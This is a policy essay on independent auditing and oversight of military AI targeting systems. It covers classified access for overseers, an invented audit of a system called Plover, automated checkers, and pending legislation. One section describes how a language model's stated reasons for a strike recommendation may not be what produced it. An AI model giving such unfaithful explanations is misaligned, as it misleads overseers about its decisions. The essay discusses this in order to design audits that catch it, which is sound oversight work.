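A reviewer who arrives after a strike has time, but must also be able to see the records and understand them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the two obstacles to this the "double black box". The first box is secrecy, because classification hides military and intelligence decisions from the public. The second is the AI model, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot tell how it reached a particular output. An inspector with the highest clearance could read the whole file on a strike and still not learn why the software had ranked one building above another.

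In *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her book for Just Security, Deeks argues that when the public cannot examine a decision, it depends on others to do so. In the United States these are mainly Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. They have to judge whether the decision was lawful and effective, who is responsible for it and whether officials can justify it. These judgements are harder when part of the reasoning took place inside a model that the officials do not fully understand.

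She would strengthen these substitutes for public scrutiny and add less obvious ones. Congress could regulate high-risk uses of AI as it regulates covert action. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which she suggested requiring the president to sign off on such uses. She also looks to foreign allies, US states and technology companies, which sometimes know what the government is doing in secret and have something it needs, though she concedes that none of them sees everything.

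Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal research and advocacy group, is less hopeful. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), her review of the book, points out that the existing rules for notifying Congress assume separate, identifiable actions. A battlefield system may run day and night, so Congress would have to decide which outputs or incidents it wanted to hear about. Its members and staff might also lack the expertise to evaluate what they received. One answer would be to require a notice when forces adopt a system or change its model, or when its error rate exceeds a set limit, but someone would still have to measure the errors.

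Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, because they lobby for more military AI. Anthropic objected to some uses of Claude, which she might not have predicted, but the department then excluded the company. She is more optimistic about publication. The government has released redacted opinions from the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance, which suggests that it could disclose more about military AI than officials usually claim it can.

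Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to an audit than a model's opacity. An auditor can measure how often a model is wrong without knowing how it works, but needs the records to measure anything. At Minab, for instance, a person could have read both the outdated database entry and the analyst's remarks. Opacity matters more when an auditor wants to know where the model will fail next.

### Overseers with their own access

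Intelligence oversight bodies in Norway, the Netherlands and Britain already work inside classified systems. Their annual reports describe what they can see: the EOS Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) and IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| | Norway: EOS Committee | Netherlands: CTIVD | Britain: IPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
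| Whom it oversees | All intelligence, surveillance and security services, including military ones | The general and military intelligence services | About 600 public authorities that use surveillance powers |
| Access | Searches the services' systems without telling them what it is looking for | Direct access to all relevant information and systems; staff must answer questions, under oath if necessary | Approves warrants in advance and inspects their use; 393 inspections in 2024 |
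| Technical help | A secretariat, and two of seven members with special legal and technological expertise | Can hire outside experts | A panel of technical advisers |
| Difficulty | A long, poorly documented list of stored data that keeps changing | Some findings are too secret to publish | A minister refused to hand over documents |

The Norwegian and Dutch bodies judge whether the services obey the law, not whether they work well. An auditor of a targeting system would have to judge both. But these bodies show that outsiders can search secret systems without endangering operations. In a letter appended to the EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025), the head of the Norwegian foreign intelligence service wrote that the committee has its own access cards and several workstations on his premises.

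That report also shows the limits of access. The Norwegian service copies data from cables that cross the border. It is allowed to store metadata, such as a message's sender and time, in bulk, but the content of messages only for targets a court has approved. In December 2024 the committee asked how the service kept the two apart. In January the service discovered that it was storing the subject lines of emails, which it later agreed were content, and switched off the module responsible. In April it found two more modules with the same fault. It did not disable the last of the faulty functions until late August or early September.

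The service's head argued that oversight had worked because the committee could follow the case "more or less in real time". But it was his own staff who found the subject lines, perhaps prompted by the committee's question. The committee explained that the service's list of stored data types was very long, lacked the detail needed to assess every type and changed regularly without adequate documentation. Parts of the software were also bought from outside and not originally designed for the service. Maven combines many data sources with commercial software that changes often, so its auditors could expect similar problems.

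The Dutch committee first had to find out where the services were using AI. It has monitored their data systems since September 2023 but did not announce an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis until two years later. The study is meant to give an overview of the uses and their risks, and the committee will then decide whether to examine the lawfulness of those uses. Even with full access, an auditor of military AI may also have to start by listing where AI is used.

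### Secrets, contractors and allies

Security clearances can give auditors access to classified information, but not control over what the public learns. In Norway, whoever issues information decides whether to classify it. In Britain, the prime minister decides, after consulting the commissioner's office, whether to publish the annual report in full. The Dutch committee gives its secret findings to ministers and a parliamentary committee. The Norwegian special report was nevertheless entirely unclassified, and described the fault and gave the dates. Requiring clearances also worsens the shortage of experts.

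A legal right of access does not guarantee prompt access. In 2023 the British foreign secretary denied the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal, and the documents were released in September 2024. A developer could replace its model several times during such a delay.

Contractors may refuse to show auditors their code or training data because competitors could copy it. Deeks expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it, as Patel notes. An auditor can measure a model's errors without seeing its code or training data by running it on cases the auditor chooses, on a computer the contractor cannot monitor. The auditor needs more access to find out why the errors occur or whether the contractor trained the model on the test cases. The government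 could write both kinds of access into the contract and bind auditors to confidentiality. Some contractors would probably charge more or not bid, but the government would have less leverage to demand access once it depended on the product.

Data from allies is harder to obtain, because the audited government may have promised not to share it. The Norwegian committee has no right to inspect "particularly sensitive information", which includes the identities of foreign partners' sources and some of their most sensitive operations. Parliament based this exception on a decision from 1999 and upheld it in 2017. Deeks hopes that allies will restrain secret conduct, but protecting their information can also be a reason to keep auditors out.

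Allies could agree to let each other's auditors see shared data, or each ally could have its own auditors check the data and pass on the result. Some allies might respond by sharing less. Oversight bodies from Norway, Britain, Canada and several other countries already meet to compare methods, but only at an unclassified level, so a joint audit would need new rules. In the meantime, auditors should publish the number of cases they could not see. If 10% of cases are closed to them and 1% of the rest contain errors, the error rate across all cases could be from 0.9% to 10.9%.

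### Missing logs and changing models

The Norwegian service deleted the affected dataset in September 2025 without first counting the subject lines it had stored, so the committee could establish that the service had broken the law, but not on what scale. Deletion was a reasonable way to end the unlawful storage, but the service had already kept the data for months for a technical investigation, and a count during that time would probably have done little further harm to privacy.

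Armed forces could forbid the deletion of targeting records until an auditor has counted them and kept a sealed sample. They could also number recommendations consecutively, so that a gap would reveal a missing record, and immediately copy each entry to a separate store that the operator cannot alter. The numbering would cost almost nothing, but the separate store would be expensive to protect because an enemy who broke into it would learn what the armed forces knew about every target.

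Auditors face another problem when a model runs on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can change it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that a supplier could alter or withdraw a model that a military depends on, or leave the military unable to reconstruct why the model refused a request. They recommend that the state keep its own logs, control which version it uses, and be able to return to an earlier one. They have not tested this design, which is a public version of their own proprietary framework, but an audit clearly requires version control, because auditors could not rerun past cases on a model that the vendor had since replaced.

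Staying on one version also keeps its faults and conflicts with Hegseth's aim of deploying new models within 30 days. An easier precaution is to send the model the same few hundred stored cases every day and look for a sudden change in its answers. This would reveal many unannounced changes, though not what the vendor had changed. State-owned logs protect the military from its supplier, but the auditor still needs a separate copy.

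### The skills an audit needs

Auditing a targeting system takes more skills than one person is likely to have. A statistician has to design the sample, and an engineer has to test the model and trace an entry through several databases. An imagery analyst has to tell a school from a barracks. The team also needs a former member of a targeting cell, and a lawyer to judge whether the checks met the attacker's legal duties.

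Britain's commissioner gets help from the Technical Advisory Panel, a group of six experts whose members accompany inspectors. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, told Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that inspectors may know what they want to find out but not the details of the technology. An expert can then help them phrase the question or understand the answer.

The panel has little time for this. Each member is contracted for 20 days a year, though Calder says she works more. The six contracts together provide 120 days, roughly half of one full-time job. Members divide their time about equally between inspections, advising the commissioners, and following new technology. That leaves about 40 days for inspections, and the office carried out 393 of them in 2024. Part-time experts may be enough to explain a system to inspectors, but testing one would take a permanent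 team. The government also cut the office's budget by about 4% for 2025–26, while demand for its work was growing.

The panel has also produced a framework that helps officials assess whether a use of AI in surveillance is proportionate and limits the invasion of privacy (IPCO, 2025). An auditor of targeting would need other tools as well, because a system that barely intrudes on privacy can still mislabel a building.

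Three of the six members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services. They know how such organisations work but may be inclined to trust them, so pairing them with academics is sensible. But technical skill doesn't protect an overseer from false statements. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had given the commissioner's office false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent and persuaded the office to change a report. The office said it had been "misled", according to Computer Weekly. Overseers have good reason to let a service check a draft for mistakes, as the Norwegian and Dutch committees do, but they should change a finding only after seeing the underlying record.

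### Why a model's explanation is not enough

The reasons that some software gives for its recommendations do not necessarily open the second black box, because they may not be what led to the recommendations. Suppose a language model recommends striking a building "because military vehicles are parked outside". The model produced that sentence as it produces any other text, by generating words that were likely to follow from its input. Nothing in this process guarantees that the vehicles affected the recommendation. It may have depended entirely on an old database entry that listed the building as a barracks, and the model may have mentioned vehicles only because reports on targets usually give that sort of reason.

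An auditor can test the explanation by changing the evidence. If the model still recommends the strike after the auditor removes the vehicles from the image, the vehicles were not necessary for the result. If it stops recommending the strike when the auditor removes only the database entry, the entry was necessary. Removing one at a time is not conclusive, because either might have been enough alone, so the auditor should also remove both. An edited image may also make the model behave strangely because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Testing many similar cases would reduce that risk.

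Explanations can still give analysts something to check. If a system recommends targeting a building and its explanation mentions vehicles parked outside, an analyst can look for them. If there are none, the recommendation deserves more scrutiny. But finding the vehicles doesn't show that they influenced the model or that the building was a lawful target.

### Automated checks at the system's speed

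Software could examine every recommendation as it appears, which a human auditor cannot do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, of which ten are wrong. A checking program that flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones would produce about 59 flags. If each flag took 30 minutes to review, four people could review them all in a day, whereas reviewing all 1,000 recommendations would take 63 people. The program would still miss one wrong recommendation, and about five of every six flags would be false alarms, so reviewers could learn to dismiss them.

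*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would link each AI system to a person or organisation with legal responsibility for it. The system's permissions would be written as machine-readable legal instruments. Software would evaluate these while the system was running, using the law in force at the time of each act. The scheme also includes a way to revoke a system's authority. It is mainly for AI agents in business and government, but a section on defence treats the mission plan itself as one of these instruments.

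The independent registry addresses a weakness in self-certification. Blycha and colleagues argue that if only the organisation deploying an agent writes its controls, they may limit what the agent can reach but do not settle what authority it acts under. The architecture is still a proposal, and its inventors list empirical testing and a formal analysis of possible attacks among the open questions.

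The value of an automated check on targeting would depend on the rule it applies. A program can easily block a strike outside a marked area or reject a database entry that nobody has checked for a year, but it cannot reliably judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A program that applies only the exact rules would still be useful, provided nobody treats its approval as a finding that the strike is lawful.

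An overseer should also be wary of blocking strikes itself. If its software can stop an attack, the overseer becomes part of the operation and may later have to investigate its own mistake. It would be better for the operator to run the blocking checks and for the overseer to run a separate program that records suspicious cases and what the operator did about them. Britain's advisory panel does not work on automating oversight. Norway's committee is closer to doing so. It has asked the intelligence service to build functions into its collection system that make oversight easier.

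### Who checks the checker?

The obvious objection is that an automated checker also needs checking. If people cannot trust the targeting software without a second program to check it, they have no reason to trust the second without a third, and so on.

The usual way to avoid an endless chain of checkers is to make the checker much simpler than the system it checks. A rule with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, and a computer can test them all. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could test an image-recognition model on all of them. The chain can therefore end at a program short enough for an independent engineer to read and test in full. This doesn't work if the checker is itself a large AI model, because it would need as many trials as any other model to support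 a claim about its reliability.

Even a fully tested checker fails if its information is wrong. A block on striking protected sites could have failed this way at Minab. If five of the ten wrong recommendations in the earlier example came from an old database that the checker also used, it would pass all five. Even if it caught 90% of the others, five or six wrong recommendations would get through on an average day instead of one.

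The checker therefore needs at least one source that the targeting system does not use, such as a recent satellite image or a public map. The school in Minab, for example, had a website. Public sources can also be wrong, and an enemy could protect a missile store by marking it as a school. If the sources disagree, the software should pass the case to a person who can look at the building again.

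## Carrying out an audit and acting on its findings

Suppose an armed force uses a system called Plover, which searches satellite images, drone video and a database of known sites, and recommends buildings and vehicles as targets. Plover and its figures are invented. Its developer claims that at most 1% of its recommendations are wrong. In March and April, version 4.2 made 30,000 recommendations, and operators approved 27,000 of them. Independent auditors have to find out whether the developer's claim is true.

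### One audit from start to finish

The auditors begin by writing down what counts as an error. They count a recommendation as wrong if the object was not what Plover classified it as, or was not a military objective on that day. They also state that they will examine version 4.2 and test it against the developer's own limit of 1%. If they chose a limit after seeing the results, either side could accuse them of choosing it to get the conclusion they wanted.

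Next, the auditors copy the logs onto their own computers and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. They compare the logs with records that other people keep, such as counts of missiles fired. They draw the sample only after these steps, because a command that knew which cases they wanted could alter those files before handing them over.

For the main sample, the auditors pick 600 recommendations at random from all 30,000, including those that operators refused. They also pick 200 at random from the 3,000 that operators approved in under ten seconds.

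Two analysts judge each case separately. They see the intelligence available at the time and anything learned since, but not Plover's answer or the operator's decision. They might still assume that every location was a recommended target, so the auditors mix in 200 locations that Plover never recommended. A third analyst settles disagreements.

If two analysts each spend 30 minutes on every case, the main sample takes 600 hours of work in total. The fast approvals and the decoys add 200 hours each, and the third analyst adds 50 if the first two disagree on a tenth of the 1,000 cases. Six people could do this in four to five weeks, provided the evidence is already in the files.

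The analysts find 12 errors in the main sample, a rate of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%, or between 330 and 1,050 wrong recommendations among the 30,000. Because the whole interval is above 1%, the result contradicts the developer's claim, though only narrowly. If the developer had claimed 3%, the same 12 errors would have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

A real audit would also include cases that nobody could settle. If there were 30 of those in addition to the 12 errors, anywhere from 2% to 7% of the recommendations in the sample could be wrong, and the auditors should report both figures.

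The auditors leave the extra fast approvals out of the estimate. Suppose the analysts find 14 errors among those 200 cases, or 7%. Adding them to the main sample would give 26 errors in 800 cases, or 3.3%. That is too high, because fast approvals would make up about a third of the combined sample but only a tenth of Plover's recommendations. Approving a recommendation quickly can't make it wrong, so the auditors would look for something else these cases had in common, such as busy nights with poor images.

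Operators had refused three of the 12 wrong recommendations and approved the other nine. This suggests they catch a quarter of Plover's errors, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 9% to 53%. The auditors would need planted errors to measure it properly.

Finally, the auditors replay the 600 cases on an archived copy of version 4.2. If its answers differ from those in the logs, the copy or the logs may be wrong, or the model may not always give the same answer to the same input. Running each case several times would help to show which. The auditors then correct the inputs for the 12 errors, one at a time. Suppose seven errors disappear when they replace an outdated database entry, but Plover still mistakes lorries for missile launchers in the other five. The command then knows that it has to repair its database, because retraining the model alone would leave most of the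 errors in place.

### When to audit

An audit before first use has to rely on stored cases and exercises, so it can't show how tired staff will use the system in a war.

Changes to the system should lead to another audit. A US Senate bill, S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require a new review after changes to a system's algorithms, mission, surroundings or intended targets, among others, but only if they "materially differ" from what officials approved before. The department would presumably judge that itself. A fixed rule would leave less room for argument. For example, auditors could review a system again whenever forces first use it in a new country or against a new kind of target, or whenever a new version changes its answer on more than 20 of 1,000 stored cases.

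Some audits should come at random times, because a command that expects auditors every March can add reviewers just for that month. A one-in-six chance of an audit each month would give an average of two a year, but there would be an 11% chance of a year with none, so the rule also needs a maximum gap between audits.

Serious harm should always lead to an audit. The rule could name in advance the events that require one, such as a strike on a school or a credible report of several civilian deaths. Reports from outside groups should count, since a command may not know whom it killed or may not want to say. This kind of audit starts from one strike and searches for others with the same fault, so it doesn't produce an error rate.

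### Powers after a finding

The finding about Plover would change nothing if the command were free to ignore it, just as the under secretary for policy was free to disagree with the inspector general about civilian harm. A named official should have to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, by a set date.

Officials who miss the deadline for answering an audit should also face some penalty. Congress already has mild ones. Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's draft of this year's defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. A similar restriction could apply here.

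Auditors and legislators also need answers from contractors. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, an executive order from November requires federal contractors to alert the White House to any congressional questions about their government work. This would not forbid companies to answer, but it might make them more cautious.

Auditors also need a way to limit the use of a faulty system. Officials have less room to bargain over the response if they agree on it before anyone knows the audit's result. The table shows one possible scale of responses for Plover.

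| Result of the audit | Response |
|---|---|
| Whole interval below the claimed limit | Normal use continues |
| Interval includes the limit | Use continues while the auditors examine more cases |
| Whole interval above the limit | Every target needs a second, independent source until the system passes a retest |
| Whole interval above five times the limit, or important logs missing | Use stops until the system passes a retest |

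Plover would need a second source for every target. The scale also requires a minimum sample size. Without one, a command could hand over so few records that the interval always included the limit.

The retest has to include enough cases to give a repaired system a fair chance of passing. If it had to show with 95% confidence that Plover's error rate was below 1%, Plover could make at most one error in 600 new cases. A repaired version that was wrong 0.5% of the time would fail about four times in five. With 3,000 cases it would pass nearly nine times in ten, but two analysts would need 3,000 hours to judge them. A rule that required less analyst time would lift the restriction once the estimated error rate fell below 1% and require sampling to continue afterwards.

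The full report should go straight to a legislative committee whose members can read secret material, because the department could delay a report that had to pass through its own offices. The public should at least learn how many cases the auditors examined, what error rate they found and whether the command accepted their recommendations.

### The proposals and their status

By early December 2026, no legislature appeared to have given an outside auditor all these powers over military AI. Several proposals contain some of them:

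- Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697 on 8 June. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign of progress since.
- The annual US defence authorisation bill, now for fiscal 2027, exists in two versions. The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee based the AI rules mostly on a rival bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House passed its own version on 22 July, as reported in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.
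- Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in April 2026 that AI systems should need certification before the department awards a contract.
- Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, calls on states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they meet certain conditions. No state appears to have done so.
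- Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. This is an academic proposal.

| Proposal | Compelling an answer | Restricting or suspending use | Retesting | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4697 | The defence secretary must explain non-compliance to Congress | Use stops if the secretary cannot attest compliance | After significant changes | Six congressional committees |
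| Defence authorisation bill | House version includes a programme to track and fix AI faults | No power for outside auditors reported | Senate draft sets testing criteria | Incident records, with no public release reported |
| Certification (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | The system must meet standards before purchase | Can prevent a purchase | Before purchase | The military and Congress |
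| Moratorium (Human Rights Watch) | Asks states for immediate transparency | Stops all use as the basis for targeting | Calls for common testing practice | Includes the public |
| 72-hour notice (Malik and colleagues) | The oversight body questions staff in closed session | None | None | The oversight body, with a redacted public summary |

#### The Schiff bill

S. 4697 goes furthest towards a power to suspend. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered system in use. If the secretary could not attest that a system met the bill's main requirements, the department would have to "immediately cease all use" of it.

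But the secretary would be certifying the department's own systems. The bill names no outside auditor and requires only that cleared department staff be able to audit the systems. The international standard is no stronger. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, quotes a non-binding declaration, by then endorsed by 54 states, under which each state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit its military AI.

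The bill's wording on suspension is also unclear. When the secretary stops using a system, the repair plan must include any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". A future secretary could argue that this allows the system to stay in service, and the bill sets no end date for such an exception.

Maven might be exempt from many of the requirements. The rules on records and prior review do not apply to systems that are not weapons or that only identify potential targets. Maven does more than identify targets, because it also matches them with weapons, but lawyers could still argue that it isn't a weapon. If it counted as a "semi-autonomous" weapon, it would need records but could still be exempt from prior review.

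The twice-yearly reports to Congress would be harder to avoid, because they cover significant operational use of any AI in the department. They must describe serious incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. If the bill had been in force in February, Congress could have expected an account of the Minab strike, written by the department itself, by about the end of August, provided the department accepted that the strike involved AI.

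The bill also requires the secretary to let staff report concerns about AI confidentially, but this confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception may be meant to deny protection to wrongdoers, but staff could read it as a warning that reports of lawbreaking won't stay confidential.

#### The defence authorisation bill

The Senate committee's draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, require records of how systems select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force.

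The draft assigns much of the testing to DOT&E, the weapons-testing office, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported in June that the House committee had paired the programme with a framework for deploying AI models faster. The programme seems the most likely part to survive, since both chambers want to record AI incidents. Auditors could use the reports to choose cases, but not to calculate an error rate, because the reports would cover only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

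The Senate never voted on its committee's draft. Democrats blocked debate in July over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and staff began merging the two versions in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, predicted that there would be no final vote before December and that the bill would probably become law in some form.

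Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. Their committees could subpoena Maven's records without a new law, although the department might resist.

#### Certification, moratorium and notification

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that each certified system come with a model card, a standard document listing its tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once forces have a system. This is true of features such as logging, which are hard to add later, so buyers should require them before signing a contract. But certification at purchase can't reveal an outdated database or careless approvals two years later. If the vendor fills in the model card, it is also self-certification unless someone outside the company repeats the tests.

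The moratorium that Human Rights Watch wants would require states to show, before they adopt a system, that people can control it at the speed and scale of actual use and that it is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Now, forces usually adopt a system first, and critics then have to show that it is dangerous. The group's best argument is that forces are testing AI in battle on people who have not agreed to take part. Auditors could keep working during a moratorium by replaying old cases.

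However, the conditions include no error limit, so states could argue for years about whether they had met them. A strict reading of "explainable" might rule out neural networks permanently, even those that made fewer mistakes than people. And a moratorium on AI would not have corrected the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

Malik and colleagues propose a notice instead of a ban. It would confirm that officials had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The oversight body could then question the staff who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false written assurance is easy to produce, but that several people would struggle to keep up a false story under questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea.

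Their comparison of six national oversight bodies suggests why such a rule would be hard to adopt. At most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's cannot review particular operations, even past ones. Legislators in these countries got access to secrets partly by promising to stay out of current operations.

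A 72-hour rule for targeting software would need a different trigger. Separate notices for 342 targets a day would overwhelm a committee, but one notice for each new system or major version would be manageable. US law already requires notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as raids to kill or capture a particular person, so a short deadline is possible. The duty to notify should begin when a commander authorises the system. Malik and colleagues admit that if it began with an internal finding, officials could avoid the duty by never making a finding.

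### The risk of suspending a system in combat

Commanders may object that a suspension could get their own troops killed. That risk depends partly on what replaces the software. Plover makes about 500 recommendations a day, of which ten are wrong. Suppose staff without it could produce only 100 a day, of which three were wrong. Suspending Plover would then cut wrong recommendations from ten a day to three, although the error rate would rise from 2% to 3%. It would also leave about 390 real military targets a day unidentified, and some of them might be launchers about to fire on a city.

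The error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to suspend the software. Auditors should also measure how often staff make mistakes without it, and commanders should say which targets they would lose if it were suspended. Like slowing decisions down, suspending the software is likely to hamper operations much less when the targets are fixed buildings than in missile defence.

Human Rights Watch argues that forces cannot use time pressure as an excuse if they created it themselves by choosing a faster method of attack. This is a good answer to a commander who says that 500 targets a day leave no time for a second source, but a poor one when the enemy determines how fast forces must act.

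Jamming is another difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that autonomy can allow a drone to complete its mission when it would otherwise stop working after losing contact. A suspension should therefore normally prevent new launches but not switch off drones already in flight. The group also warns that mistakes are most dangerous when nobody can recall the weapon, so auditors should be stricter about letting such weapons launch.

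Graded powers avoid many of these problems. The auditors could stop Plover from recommending buildings but let it keep tracking launchers, or require a second source only for database entries more than a year old. These limits would deal with most of the errors in the example without taking the system away from troops under fire.

Commanders would still need an emergency exemption for unforeseen cases. The commander should sign it, and it should name the system, the area and the reason, and expire after perhaps 14 days. Each renewal should need a more senior signature, and the auditors and the legislative committee should receive a copy within 72 hours. Logging should continue during the exemption so that auditors can later count the mistakes made under it.

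Malik and colleagues explain that under Canadian law, a minister can postpone a parliamentary committee's review of a current operation if the review would cause harm, but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. For targeting software, it would be safer to end the postponement on a fixed date, because a military operation can last for years.

### What publication could tell an enemy

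Some findings would help an enemy. If auditors reported that Plover overlooks launchers parked under a certain kind of netting, the enemy would start using that netting. An overall error rate of 2% is much less useful to an enemy, because it doesn't reveal which objects Plover gets wrong. A finding that most errors came from old database entries falls in between. It could encourage an enemy to move weapons into buildings that had recently changed use, but it would also let outsiders check whether the command had updated its records.

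The auditors could publish the number of cases, the error rate and any restrictions within, say, 90 days, but withhold technical weaknesses until the developer has fixed them. That delay should have a limit, such as one year, which only someone outside the department can extend. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the Minab report until after an election, which suggests the risk of letting the department alone decide how long a delay lasts.

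Even the basic figures could be sensitive during a war, for example if they revealed how many targets a force could find in a day. In that case, the auditors could publish the error rate without the total number of recommendations, and give the total to the legislative committee. If they used an emergency exemption to withhold the error rate as well, they should announce the exemption and its expiry date.
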